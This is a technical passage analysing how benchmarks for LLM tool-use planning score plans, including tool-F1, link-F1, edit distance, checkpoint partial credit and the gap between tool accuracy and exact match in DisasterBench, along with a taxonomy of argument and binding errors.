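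Scores for argument values are hard to interpret when the values are free text. On the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 in one setting gets an F1 of 88.46 for tools, 78.80 for links and 51.02 for argument values. They report the last score in an appendix, with a warning, because two differently worded prompts for an image generator can ask for the same picture. The missing 49 points include both real mistakes and harmless rewordings, and we can't tell from the score how many there are of each.

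### TaskBench's graph scores

Scoring tools and links separately goes back at least to *TaskBench* (November 2023), which reports one F1 for a plan's tools, or nodes, and another for its links, or edges. A predicted edge counts only if the tools at both ends are right. It also includes the two kinds of argument F1 described above and an edit distance for plans that form a chain. An appendix adds all-or-nothing scores for the set of nodes, the set of edges and the whole graph.

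A link doesn't mean the same thing in all of its tasks. One set of tasks uses 23 AI models from Hugging Face, and two models can be linked only if the first outputs the type of data that the second takes as input, which allows 225 links. Another set uses 40 everyday services, such as shopping and web search. Any service can follow any other, which allows 1,560 links (40 × 39), and a link mostly shows which service comes first. GPT-4's edge F1 is 54.70 on the first set and 80.53 on the second. Part of that difference may come from what a link means in each set rather than from how well GPT-4 connects tools.

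*TaskBench* checks its scores by comparing its ranking of models with a ranking by people. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.78. This is good evidence that the scores rank models sensibly. It is weaker evidence that they measure the quality of a single plan accurately, because the models tested range from Llama 2 13B to GPT-4, and even a fairly crude score could be enough to rank those two correctly.

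### Edit distance, matched calls and the correct opening

Tool-F1 ignores order. If a plan predicts flood depths before converting the rainfall data, its tool-F1 is still 1. Edit distance does take order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the predicted list of tools into the reference list. To normalise it, researchers usually divide by the length of the longer list:

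normalised edit distance = edits / max(n, m),

where n and m are the numbers of steps in the predicted and reference plans. Lower is better. The flood plan with its last two tools swapped needs two replacements, so it gets 2/3.

But the equally good plan for the hazy photo, which detects objects before counting people, also gets 2/3. *TaskBench* avoids this problem by computing edit distance only for chains.

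Even on chains, edit distance and link-F1 can disagree. GPT-4's link-F1 on chains is higher for the everyday services (83.47) than for a set of multimedia tools (69.29), but its edit distance, where lower is better, is worse (38.69 against 28.93, on a scale of 0 to 100). This is possibly because GPT-4 listed the services in one order and declared links that implied another, which the format allows because it has separate lists for tools and links.

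Two other scores look at whole steps. The first is the share of calls matched in full, where a call counts only if its tool and all its inputs are right:

matched calls = number of fully correct calls / max(n, m).

Dividing by the longer length means that both missing and extra calls lower the score. Basu and colleagues report a similar measure, partial sequence accuracy, along with F1 scores for functions and parameters.

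The second is the length of the correct opening stretch. If k is the number of steps before the first error, then

correct opening = k / max(n, m).

Chen and colleagues don't report this fraction, but they look for the first error in each plan, and its position gives k. If the first error is in step 2, counting from 0, then steps 0 and 1 are right and k is 2.

### The four faulty plans

The table gives every score for plans B to E. A call here means a tool and its inputs, and links come from the declared dependencies.

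| Score | B (wrong reference) | C (wrong file) | D (missing dependency) | E (extra step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Link-F1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Argument-value F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Normalised edit distance (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Matched calls | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct opening | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tool accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
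| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan D gets every call right but still fails exact match. If the scores for matched calls and the correct opening also compared dependency fields, D would get 0.67 on both. Its link-F1 would be 1 if the links were taken from the inputs instead of the dependency fields.

The official who asked about the flood would be happy with E and would find B and C useless, but Tool-F1 and edit distance both rank E last. Argument-value F1, matched calls and the correct opening all rank E above B and C. Link-F1 ranks C first because C's links are perfect and the file name doesn't affect the score.

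None of these scores is enough alone, but pairs can be informative. B and C have the same argument-value F1, but link-F1 shows that B's error is in a connection while C's is in a value from the request.

### Why DisasterBench's "partial-credit" scores are different

Each of the component accuracies that Chen and colleagues call "partial-credit" checks one aspect of the whole plan, so a single wrong step gives the plan a zero on that check. For example, tool accuracy is 1 only if the edit distance is 0.

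Average tool-F1 and tool accuracy look similar and are easy to confuse. Suppose two models each write 30 three-step plans. The first gets two of the three tools right in every plan. The second gets all three right in 20 plans and none right in the other 10. Both have an average tool-F1 of 0.67, but the first has a tool accuracy of 0% and the second 67%. Someone who will run the plans unchecked should want the second model. Someone who will correct each plan by hand might prefer the first, because each of its plans has only one wrong tool to replace.

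The difference matters most in practice for plans of the wrong length. By the published percentages, about 1,300 of the 8,523 failed plans, or 15%, matched the reference at every step until one of the two ended. Some, like E, went on too long, and others stopped too soon. They get 0 on all four of DisasterBench's scores, the same as a plan that starts with the wrong tool. Scoring them by their correct opening would give most of them substantial credit.

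### Checkpoints in running systems

When an agent works in a live or simulated system, a grader can give partial credit without a reference plan by checking whether certain events happened along the way.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated phone with 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios. One scenario, in which the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off, has four milestones. The agent must turn on cellular service and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the messaging tool with the right arguments. The fourth milestone is that the phone's message database contains the message.

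Each milestone v_i has a similarity measure, sim, that gives a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the phone's state after a given turn matches it. A phone setting has to match exactly, while the text of a message earns credit for overlapping words. The grader pairs each milestone with a turn in the conversation and keeps the best pairing that respects the required order. With m milestones, the score is

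score = max over allowed pairings of (1/m) × Σ sim(v_i, state at the paired turn).

An agent that turns on the service, finds the contact and then stops gets 2/4, even though nobody receives a message. Lu and colleagues defend partial credit with a run in which GPT-4o used up its turns sorting out the phone's settings. The model failed the final milestone but passed earlier ones, so they could see that it could fix the settings but took too many turns to do so.

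The benchmark also has minefields, events that must not happen, and the whole score becomes 0 if one does. In one scenario, GPT-4 hit a minefield because it had no way to find out the current time and used a made-up timestamp in a calculation. However, an agent can avoid minefields by doing nothing. In scenarios that lack a necessary tool, Mistral 7B scores 76.8 and GPT-4o only 42.0, although Mistral 7B averages 29.8 over all scenarios and GPT-4o averages 73.0. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores here a side effect, not an achievement.

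Researchers still use the benchmark. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) ran nine models on it, which scored from 0.420 to 0.726 before any form of memory was added. They also sort scenarios into successes and failures, which requires a cut-off when scores are fractional. *AgencyBench* (2026), which scores an agent's finished work from 0 to 10, counts 60% or more as a pass.

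Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, give more weight to some checkpoints than to others. Their agents do office work in a simulated software company. Each of the 175 tasks has checkpoints worth a certain number of points, depending on how much they matter to the result. In one task these are copying a code repository, building the program and launching it as a server. The score adds a bonus for finishing:

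partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × full completion,

where full completion is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 90% of the points on a task but misses the last checkpoint gets 0.45.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. From these two numbers, we can calculate that it earned 48.3% of the points on an average task. Since finished tasks earn all of their points, it earned about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. When it failed, it typically left most of the work undone, even though the 39.3% might suggest that it usually got close.

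Part credit can also apply to the final answer. A grader could split the reference answer into separate claims and compute

claim coverage = required claims present in the answer / required claims.

One task in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that use real tools, is to find which of four technology companies had the lowest share price when it went public, and by what percentage that price was below the highest. An answer with the right company and the wrong percentage would have a coverage of 1/2. But Scale's *Actions, Not Words* (2025), which launched the benchmark, describes pass-or-fail scoring of the final answer, under which this answer would get no credit. It also describes a separate breakdown of the reasons for failure.

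### Problems with part scores, and some repairs

Tool-F1 ignores the order of calls, but link-F1 makes up for much of this. If no tool appears twice and all the links are right, any order that respects the links will work. Repeated tools are harder to score. Suppose a user wants the weather in three cities and the model checks only one. Ma and colleagues compare sets of tool names, so the tool-F1 is 1 even though two-thirds of the work is missing. Counting every call separately lowers it to 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.5. Links also need to connect numbered steps rather than just tool names, so that repeated calls are counted separately.

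A more serious objection is that partial credit rewards steps whose inputs are already wrong. Two of Plan C's three calls count as "right", but both process data from the wrong storm. This is reasonably defensible when nothing runs, because the score is for the model's decisions, and the model was right to convert the forecast and pass it to the flood tool. Anyone who corrects the file name has a working plan. The defence doesn't help much once an agent has acted, because the official then has a wrong flood map, however good the later decisions were.

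The correct opening avoids this by giving no credit after the first error, but it can be too harsh. Suppose that in the hazy-photo task, the agent restores the photo, miscounts the people, and then detects the objects correctly. Object detection doesn't use the count, yet the correct opening gives the plan only 1/3. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a better rule. Its checks form a graph, and a check fails automatically if one of its prerequisites failed. The score is the share of checks that pass. If we treat each step of a plan as a check, the photo plan gets 2/3 and plan C gets 0, which seems right, but someone has to write down which checks depend on which.

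Weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent X earns 60% of the points and completes 20% of the tasks, while agent Y earns 50% and completes 35%. X leads on points alone, but Y wins by 42.5% to 40% under the formula Xu and colleagues use, which gives the completion bonus a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.4 the two would tie, and nothing about the tasks determines which weight is correct. The bonus makes sense because an employer wants finished work. Xu and colleagues also report full completion, so readers can undo the weighting, as in the calculation for Gemini above.

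Weighting steps equally is also a choice, and often a worse one than weighting them by importance. It gives the same credit for copying a repository, which takes one command, as for building and launching the program, which can go wrong in many ways. Another approach is to let a decisive failure cancel other credit. Minefields do this for a whole task. Lu and colleagues also do it within each milestone by taking a geometric mean of the separate similarities, so a message with perfect text and the wrong phone number gets 0 for that milestone. They take an ordinary average across milestones, so an agent can still get half marks for a message it never sent. Both approaches depend on people who know the tasks well. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones took many rounds of revision and makes their benchmark hard to expand.

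Finally, there are two ways to average F1 over a benchmark. For task i, let c_i be the number of shared items, and a_i and b_i the numbers of items in the predicted and reference plans. Over N tasks,

average F1 = (1/N) × Σ 2c_i / (a_i + b_i)

pooled F1 = 2Σc_i / Σ(a_i + b_i).

Suppose a model answers nine one-tool requests perfectly and gets every tool wrong in a single nine-tool plan. Its F1 averaged over the ten requests is 0.9, but its F1 pooled over all the tools is 0.5, because the long plan has as many tools as the other nine requests together. In a group of 6,281 *TaskBench* tasks, plans with five or more tools make up 22% of the tasks but contain 41% of the tools.

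The benchmark's results appear to be pooled across tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall edge F1 on the Hugging Face tools is 33.36, lower than its scores for chains (39.92) and branching plans (38.55). The only other tasks use a single tool and so have no links to find, but in a pooled score any link the model predicts for them still counts as an error.

Pooling makes sense for someone who pays for each call or wants to know how often a model picks the right tool, but the plain average is better for predicting how a typical request will turn out.

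## How far tool selection overstates plan correctness

A tool score can be high even when many plans are wrong, for two reasons. Scores such as tool-F1 are averages, so a plan with two right tools out of three adds to the total even though the plan fails. Scores based only on tools also leave out arguments and links, so plan C gets full marks even though it predicts depths for the wrong storm.

To separate the two effects, let F be a model's average tool-F1, A its tool accuracy and E its exact match, all on the same plans. Then

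F − E = (F − A) + (A − E).

F − A is the amount that plans with partly wrong or out-of-order tools add to the average. A − E is the share of plans that have every tool right but contain another mistake. If F is a plain average over plans, neither difference can be negative, because a plan with a tool accuracy of 1 also has a tool-F1 of 1.

Partial credit can inflate a score even when it isn't based on counting steps. Sun and colleagues have a language model judge each plan as correct or incorrect and also grade it from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.2. GPT-4o's full plans get an average grade of 0.62, but only 19.5% of them are correct. If all the correct plans got a grade of 1, the incorrect ones averaged about 0.53. GPT-5's plans get an average grade of 0.91, and 74.5% of them are correct.

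The same judge finds a tool-use error, a misunderstanding of what a tool does, in 15.2% of GPT-4o's plans. The other 84.8% have no such error, more than four times the share of plans that are correct.

### One model's plans under five scores

Ma and colleagues scored GPT-4's full plans on m&m's in enough ways to show both effects, though the results date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The 882 tasks need one to three tools each, and 653 need three.

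| What the score requires | GPT-4's score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-F1, with partial credit and in any order | 88.46 | |
| Every tool right, in order | 70.63 | 17.83 |
| Every argument name right as well | 70.63 | 0 |
| Every argument value right as well, judging text by meaning | 43.20 | 27.43 |
| Every argument value right as well, judging text by exact string | 14.97 | 28.23 |

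The first drop comes from requiring all the tools in the right order. Some plans that fail this test might use different tools that work just as well. To find out, Ma and colleagues looked for substitutes for each tool, both by searching for tools with matching input and output types and by asking GPT-4, and then checked them by hand. For a plan that classifies an image and writes a text about it, they accepted three other ways to do the first step, including captioning the image.

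Accepting every combination of these substitutes raised GPT-4's score by only 1.81 points, which means about 16 of the 259 failed plans then passed. Most of the other failures are therefore probably real mistakes. However, the method replaces tools one position at a time, so it would miss a good plan that has its steps in a different order.

The last drop, of 28 points, comes almost entirely from string matching. In these plans, the model's text implies the reference plan's text but uses different words. A few of the plans could contain real errors, because text with a wrong detail added still implies the shorter original. For example, a prompt for "a kimono covered in dragons" implies "a kimono".

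The 27-point drop in between is harder to interpret. It includes real errors, such as passing a tool the wrong input, but also some harmless differences. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the reference prompts for text and image generators to make them more specific. One of the examples they gave it adds the words "dynamic and eye-catching" to a plain description of a baseball player swinging at a ball. A model that leaves out those adjectives fails the test of meaning, although its picture might be perfectly good.

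Running the plans gives another estimate. 97.73% of GPT-4's plans ran without an error, but that only shows that the tools accepted their inputs. People judged the results on 85 examples and found 70.00% of them correct. On 210 requests, the automatically scored similarity between the plans' final outputs and those of the reference plans averaged 60.51 out of 100.

The human figure is almost the same as the share of plans with every tool right (70.63%), and far above the 43.20% that also had the right argument values. The pattern is the same for Mixtral-8x7B, with 45.80% for tools, 28.00% for argument values judged by meaning and 42.94% from human judges. In both cases, checking argument values seems to have understated success by more than checking the whole list of tools overstated it.

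This evidence is limited because Ma and colleagues chose examples that gave reasonable results when run, so the human judges saw an easier set of tasks. Tool selection accuracy also matches human judgment less closely when GPT-4 chooses one step at a time. It then gets every tool right in 61.68% of plans, but human judges accept only 49.41% of the results.

### Right tools, wrong plan in DisasterBench

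Tool accuracy in DisasterBench requires every tool to be correct and in order, so averaging does not contribute to the difference between tool accuracy and exact match. Chen and colleagues call this difference, A − E, the semantic-execution gap.

The benchmark was designed to make choosing tools hard. Its 26 tools fall into 13 categories, and many do similar jobs under different conditions. For example, one detects objects in fog and another in low light, while one looks for anomalies in forests and another in cities. On a measure of text similarity where identical texts score 1, the descriptions of the fog and low-light tools scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.35 for all pairs of tools.

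Of the 233 tasks, 35 need one tool, 166 need a chain of tools and 32 need a branching plan. The average plan has 2.53 steps. Models receive each tool's description, inputs and outputs, but not the list of 81 permitted links between tools and data.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with five planning methods. With direct prompting, the model writes the plan immediately, and with chain-of-thought, it reasons in text first. With tree-of-thought, it writes several candidate plans and votes for the best. Reasoning via planning (RAP) searches through many partial plans and scores them along the way. With the version of ReAct used here, the model predicts what each tool would return. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

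| Method | Tool accuracy | Exact match | Gap in points | Exact match ÷ tool accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 53.1% | 44.9% | 8.2 | 85% |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.1% | 51.4% | 6.7 | 89% |
| Tree-of-thought | 55.9% | 46.9% | 9.0 | 84% |
| RAP | 49.1% | 41.2% | 7.9 | 84% |
| ReAct | 61.1% | 54.3% | 6.8 | 89% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap is smallest for chain-of-thought and ReAct because reasoning step by step helps a model keep its plan consistent, but the evidence for this is weak. Leaving out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, shrinks the difference between direct prompting and chain-of-thought from 1.5 points to 0.5. The prompts also contain different numbers of worked examples, with none in direct prompting, two in chain-of-thought and four in ReAct. The examples can't fully explain the result, though, because tree-of-thought also includes two and has the largest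 gap.

Over all 70 combinations of model and method, about 1,260 of the 8,523 failed plans, or 15%, had the right tools in the right order. Tool accuracy therefore detects most failures in this benchmark, but the number it misses varies a lot between models.

### Why the gap in points can mislead

A gap of nine points means something different for a model that usually picks the right tools than for one that rarely does. A better measure of what happens after tool selection is the conditional rate,

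exact match / tool accuracy,

which is the share of plans with the right tools that are right in every other way too. You and colleagues also look at arguments in this way, counting how often a value comes from the wrong source only in plans with the right tools.

| Model and method | Tool accuracy | Exact match | Gap in points | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tree-of-thought | 82.40% | 73.39% | 9.0 | 89% |
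| GPT-5.4, direct prompting | 60.09% | 54.08% | 6.0 | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct prompting | 60.94% | 38.63% | 22.3 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, chain-of-thought | 66.95% | 58.80% | 8.2 | 88% |
| Ministral-3B, RAP | 13.30% | 3.86% | 9.4 | 29% |

Gemini, in the first row, has the best result in the benchmark. It got the tools right in 192 plans, and 171 of those were perfect, a gap of 21. Ministral-3B, in the last row, has a gap of 22, but only 9 of its 31 plans with the right tools were perfect.

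Chen and colleagues note that the two models also have similar gaps when averaged over all five methods (9.3 and 9.7 points), and conclude that the gap doesn't clearly separate strong models from weak ones. The conditional rate does separate these two, at 88% for Gemini and 65% for Ministral-3B, but it doesn't simply track model size, since the small Qwen3.5-9B reaches 89%.

Under direct prompting, Llama-3.3-70B picks the right tools in 142 plans and GPT-5.4 in 140. But 126 of GPT-5.4's plans are fully correct, compared with 90 of Llama's. Comparing the two models only by tool accuracy would miss that GPT-5.4 produces 40% more correct plans.

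Tool accuracy can also understate an improvement. When Llama reasons before writing its plan, its tool accuracy rises by 6 points and its exact match by 20. Most of the benefit is in the arguments and links.

The conditional rate, like the similar ratios for single calls, can make a weak model look better than it is, because the model may choose the right tools mainly on requests that need only one tool and so have no links between tools to get wrong.

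### Programs that know the tools but can't plan

To see how well tool selection alone can do, Chen and colleagues tested four simple programs that use no language model. All four scored 0% on exact match.

| Program | Tool accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picks tools at random | About 0% |
| Picks tools whose descriptions share words with the request | 5.58% |
| Receives the reference plan's first tool, last tool and length | 51.07% |
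| Receives every tool in order and fills in parameters at random | 100% |

The third program scores higher than one might expect because the first and last tools are the whole list in a plan with one or two steps. Ministral-8B with ReAct happens to have the same tool accuracy, 51.07%, but its exact match is 44.21%. A program that is never right can therefore get the same tool score as a planner that is right almost half the time.

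The last program's failure shows little about how hard the rest of a plan is, because random values are a low standard. Ma and colleagues created their reference plans with simple rules. Given a list of tools and a starting file, the rules filled in each later input with a pointer to an earlier output. Similar rules would probably complete many of DisasterBench's chains correctly if given the tools.

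### When links matter but arguments don't

Wei and colleagues' planning benchmark, ComplexTool-Plan (November 2025), draws on 4,535 tools. Its strictest score, DAG exact match, leaves out argument values, so badly worded arguments don't explain why it is lower than tool-F1. The gap arises because tool-F1 averages and ignores the links between tools. The table gives results, as percentages, on 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. The hard tasks need more tools and offer more to choose from.

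| Model | Tasks | Tool-F1 | Link-F1 | Whole graph right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 92.9 | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 85.6 | 46.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | Easy | 94.9 | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | Hard | 89.7 | 49.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 77.0 | 64.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hard | 81.4 | 41.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | Easy | 98.4 | 90.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | Hard | 90.4 | 65.9 | 31.9 |

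On the hard tasks, GPT-4o's tool-F1 is still 85.6, but fewer than one in ten of its plans match the reference. DeepSeek-V3's tool-F1 rises from 77.0 on the easy tasks to 81.4 on the hard ones, while its share of matching plans falls from 51.1% to 8.2%. Claude 3.7 and the trained Qwen3-8B differ by less than a point in tool-F1 on the hard tasks, but Qwen3-8B produces three times as many matching plans.

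The 8.2% figure is probably a poor estimate of the share of DeepSeek-V3's plans that would work, because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the reference plans. Wei and colleagues had it invent a plan, write a request that the plan would satisfy, and then solve that request again to produce the final reference. When they later tested the model, it reproduced only about half of the easy plans and a twelfth of the hard ones.

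Different instructions or bad luck could explain part of this, but it also suggests that many of the hard requests have more than one reasonable plan. If so, part of the gap between tool-F1 and the strictest score reflects arbitrary choices in the reference. The trained Qwen model's advantage may also come partly from learning the choices DeepSeek-V3 tends to make, because its training included 3,000 plans from the same process.

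### Newer models

Chen and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026. Two later benchmarks make similar comparisons using models from the second half of the year, but neither measures tool accuracy in the same way.

*MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as planners on a simulated phone. In 89 tasks, the planner had to hand a job to a specialist program, such as one that operates apps through the screen, and give it the right information. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both chose the right specialist in 74 tasks (83.1%), but Claude met all the requirements in 53 tasks (59.6%) and Gemini in 46 (51.7%). Llama and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but a difference of seven tasks between Claude and Gemini could easily be chance. The 14 models averaged 79.5% for choosing the right specialist and 54.2% for meeting all the requirements.

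In another 200 tasks, the planner had to load the right written procedure before using the tools that came with it. Zhu and colleagues report details for the best model from each of seven families. All seven loaded the right procedure in at least 97% of tasks, but the share in which they also finished the job ranged from 68.5% to 94.5%. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest share, although it loaded the right procedure in 98.5% of tasks. A job counted as complete only if the language models judging it agreed that it was, so some of the failures may be the judges' mistakes.

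A more direct test is to give a model the right tools and see how it uses them. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 editing tasks in five programs for photos, graphics and 3D scenes. The agent sees a starting image and a target image, which the researchers made by applying one to five edits. In one version of each task, the agent gets the tools and their settings but no target image. In another, it gets the target and the tools and has to work out the settings.

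With the settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 both passed 100% of the tasks when they wrote their edits as a program. Without them, Claude passed 13.4% and GPT-6.1 passed 19.0%. A tool selection score would be almost useless here because the agents had been told which tools to use.

Yang and colleagues apply the agent's edits and compare the resulting image with the target, so string matching can't be the cause of these failures. Any settings that bring the image close enough to the target pass. Edits at 90% or 110% of the correct strength are close enough, but edits at half strength fail.

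These tasks are unusual because the agent has to judge the right amount by eye. In DisasterBench, the values are mostly file names from the request and references to earlier steps. The perfect scores in the first version of the editing tasks suggest that current models have little trouble copying values they are given. Some failures also came from the agents not checking their work. Both could make up to four attempts but almost always stopped after one. When Yang and colleagues made them use all four, Claude passed 29.8% and GPT-6.1 passed 50.4%.

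### The gap depends on what "tool accuracy" already requires

Some tool scores are much easier to get full marks on than others. A plan that could not run can still get full marks for tools under the lenient rules in *AgentJudgeBench*. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) requires the chosen set of tools to equal the reference set, so a longer list that contains the right tools gets no credit. Tool accuracy in DisasterBench is stricter still because it also depends on order and length.

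The stricter a tool score is, the closer it is to exact match. If 43.20% of GPT-4's plans on m&m's are correct, tool-F1 overstates that share by 45 points, while the share of those same plans with every tool in order overstates it by only 27 points.

The definition of a correct plan matters just as much. Requiring exact string matches instead of matches in meaning would add another 28 points to both gaps. *Agent Seer* (2026) makes its argument score stricter in a different way, by telling the judge to lower several parts of the score for a single mistake. A call with a wrong value also loses marks for data type, format and relevance, which widens the difference between the paper's tool and argument scores.

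It is therefore fairer to compare DisasterBench's average gap of 7 to 9 points with the 27 points from m&m's than with the 45, because the 27 also starts from plans with every tool right and in order. The remaining difference is still large, and plan length doesn't explain it, since the average plan has 2.53 steps in DisasterBench and 2.66 in m&m's. A more likely reason is that m&m's includes free text that a model can word in many ways. GPT-4 is also older than the models in DisasterBench, though by only about six months to a year in some cases.

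## How a plan with the right tools goes wrong

The gap between tool accuracy and exact match shows how many plans fail even though the model picked the right tools, but not what went wrong.

### The kinds of failure

The most common mistake is probably a wrong value, as in plan C, which uses Monday's radar file. *Agent Seer* sorts 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst fault. That fault is an inaccurate value in 223 records, an irrelevant argument in 44, a bad format in 35, a wrong data type in 31, a missing argument in 16 and a wrong argument name in 11. Wrong values often come from a calculation or a guess. On MCP-Atlas, Scale found that models get dates and units wrong even after picking the right tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) analyses 25 cases to see whether agents know when not to act. In two of them, an agent chose a value itself when it should have asked the user.

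A value can also be correct but have the wrong type or format. One tool in TRAJECT-Bench returns the Billboard Hot 100 chart for a date written like 2020-03-18. A model that supplies "March 18, 2020" has the right day, but the tool may reject the format. In another case from *AgentAbstain*, GPT-4o passes the wrong type of identifier from one tool to the next. Mixed-up identifiers are harder to catch, because a schema check can't distinguish a customer number from an order number if, for example, both have six digits.

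A missing argument can make a plan fail or make no difference. If plan R left out the rainfall, the flood model would have nothing to work with. Optional arguments matter less. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), which tests a small model on phone tasks, the reference for a phone call includes a true-or-false argument called `dial_call`, but the model gives only the number. The paper treats this as a formatting mismatch because the phone would still do the right thing. But leaving out `dial_call` has the same effect as setting it to one of its two values, so the phone would do the wrong thing whenever the reference has the other value, unless the software ignores the argument.

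Models also add arguments. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of how agents fill in parameters, describes calls with settings the user never mentioned and calls with invented argument names. In one example, the model gives an autocomplete tool an argument called "query", which the tool doesn't accept, so the call fails.

Plan B takes its data from the wrong earlier step. A similar mistake appears in an example from You and colleagues, where the request is to record a project update, transcribe the recording, convert the transcript to a PDF and email the PDF. A model trained with a rival method emails the output of the second step instead of the third, so the recipient would get the plain transcript. The model also chose a printing tool for the conversion.

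A plan can refer to the right step but use the wrong output from it. One image generator in DisasterBench can produce a low-resolution image with several colour bands or a high-resolution one. The tool that sharpens images needs the low-resolution image, and the tool that finds objects in fog needs the high-resolution one. A plan that swapped the two images would name the right tools and steps but still fail.

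Plan E contains unnecessary steps, as do many of the failures that He and colleagues examined. One model, asked for airport information on Zurich, also fetched every airport code in the world. Models also leave out steps, as in another case from *AgentAbstain*, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 act without first looking up the identifier they need.

Finally, a plan can be correct but in a format the grader can't read. Chen and colleagues ask for a fixed opening phrase followed by a JSON list in double quotes. A model that described all three steps of R correctly in ordinary sentences would score 0.

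*ToolScan* (Kokane et al.) divides the mistakes differently, into seven error patterns. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists these as too few calls, repeated calls, invented tool names, invalid output format, and wrong argument names, types or values. The list has no separate category for plan B's wrong link, which would count as a wrong argument value, just like the wrong file in plan C.

### Finding the first error

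One failed plan can contain several of these mistakes. To give each plan a single label, Chen and colleagues look for its first point of failure, the earliest step at which it departs from the reference plan. Their program works like this:

1. If the model returned nothing, record an empty output. If its text is not a valid JSON list, record a format error.
2. Pair the steps by position, up to the end of the shorter plan. For each pair in turn, check:
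   - the step number (a difference is a parameter error)
   - the tool (a difference is a tool mismatch)
   - the inputs and outputs (a difference is a parameter error)
   - the dependency (a difference is a dependency error)
   - the names of the outputs taken from the earlier step (a difference is a dependency content error).
3. If every pair matches but the lengths differ, record an early stop or extra steps.

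The program stops at the first difference it finds. Chen and colleagues then group parameter errors with both kinds of dependency error as "parameter binding" errors. They group wrong lengths, empty outputs and format errors as "structural" errors.

Steps 0 and 1 of plan B match R in every field. At step 2, the step number and the tool are right, but the input points to step 0 instead of step 1. The program records a parameter error and stops, so it never checks the dependency fields, which contain the same mistake. Plan C also gets a parameter error, at step 0. Plan D gets a dependency error at step 2, and plan E is labeled as having extra steps.

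The length check catches only steps that are missing from or added to the end of a plan. Suppose a plan leaves out the format conversion and goes straight from the rainfall forecast to the flood model. At step 1, the program finds the flood model where R has the converter and records a tool mismatch. A needless step at the start or in the middle usually gets the same label. The tool mismatch category therefore includes some plans whose real fault is a missing or extra step, and the structural category undercounts them.

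### What 8,523 failures show

Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to all 8,523 failed plans from their 14 models and five planning methods.

| First error | Share of all failures | Lowest and highest share for a method |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mismatch | 48.8% | 32.2% (RAP), 58.2% (ReAct) |
| Parameter binding | 35.8% | 28.7% (ReAct), 50.1% (RAP) |
| Structural | 15.4% | 13.1% (ReAct), 17.7% (RAP) |

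RAP, which searches through partial plans, is the only method with more parameter binding errors than tool mismatches. Plans that stop too early also make up 11.1% of its failures, compared with less than 2% for every other method. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't judge unfinished plans well enough to guide the search. This may be right, but DeepSeek-V3.2 alone produced 70 of the roughly 213 RAP plans that stopped early.

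The mix of errors depends on the tools as well as the models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ComplexFuncBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, where wrong parameter values make up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors. Booking a trip involves many dates, places and identifiers, whereas DisasterBench has fewer values to get wrong and many tools that are easy to confuse.

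The error recorded for a plan also depends on the order of the checks. *Live API-Bench* (2025) sorts failures with a script from the Berkeley leaderboard, which checks the number of calls before any tool or argument. For a plan with Monday's radar file and an extra traffic step, the first-point-of-failure procedure would record a parameter error, while the leaderboard's script would record a wrong number of calls. The script checks values last, so it reports a wrong value only when the plan passes every earlier check.

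### Similar tools and unread parameters

Nearly half of the failures in DisasterBench begin with a tool mismatch. He and colleagues read failed cases in TRAJECT-Bench and found that models often confuse similar tools. In one case, a user wants a list of hotel amenity codes, and the model picks a tool that lists amenities for Airbnb homes. In another, a user asks for "a quick read on recent air pollution". The model picks a tool for current pollution, while the reference uses one for historical data. The hotel case is clearly a mistake, but the pollution request could reasonably mean either kind of data.

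He and colleagues describe a mistake they call parameter-blind selection, in which a model chooses a tool by its description without checking which inputs it takes. For example, a user asks for airports in France, and the model picks a tool that returns a file of airports from its whole database and has no country parameter. The right tool accepts a country code. A grader would record a tool mismatch, although the underlying mistake was about parameters. The two categories therefore overlap more than the percentages suggest. He and colleagues saw this mistake much less often in Kimi-k2, which they attribute to its training on tool use.

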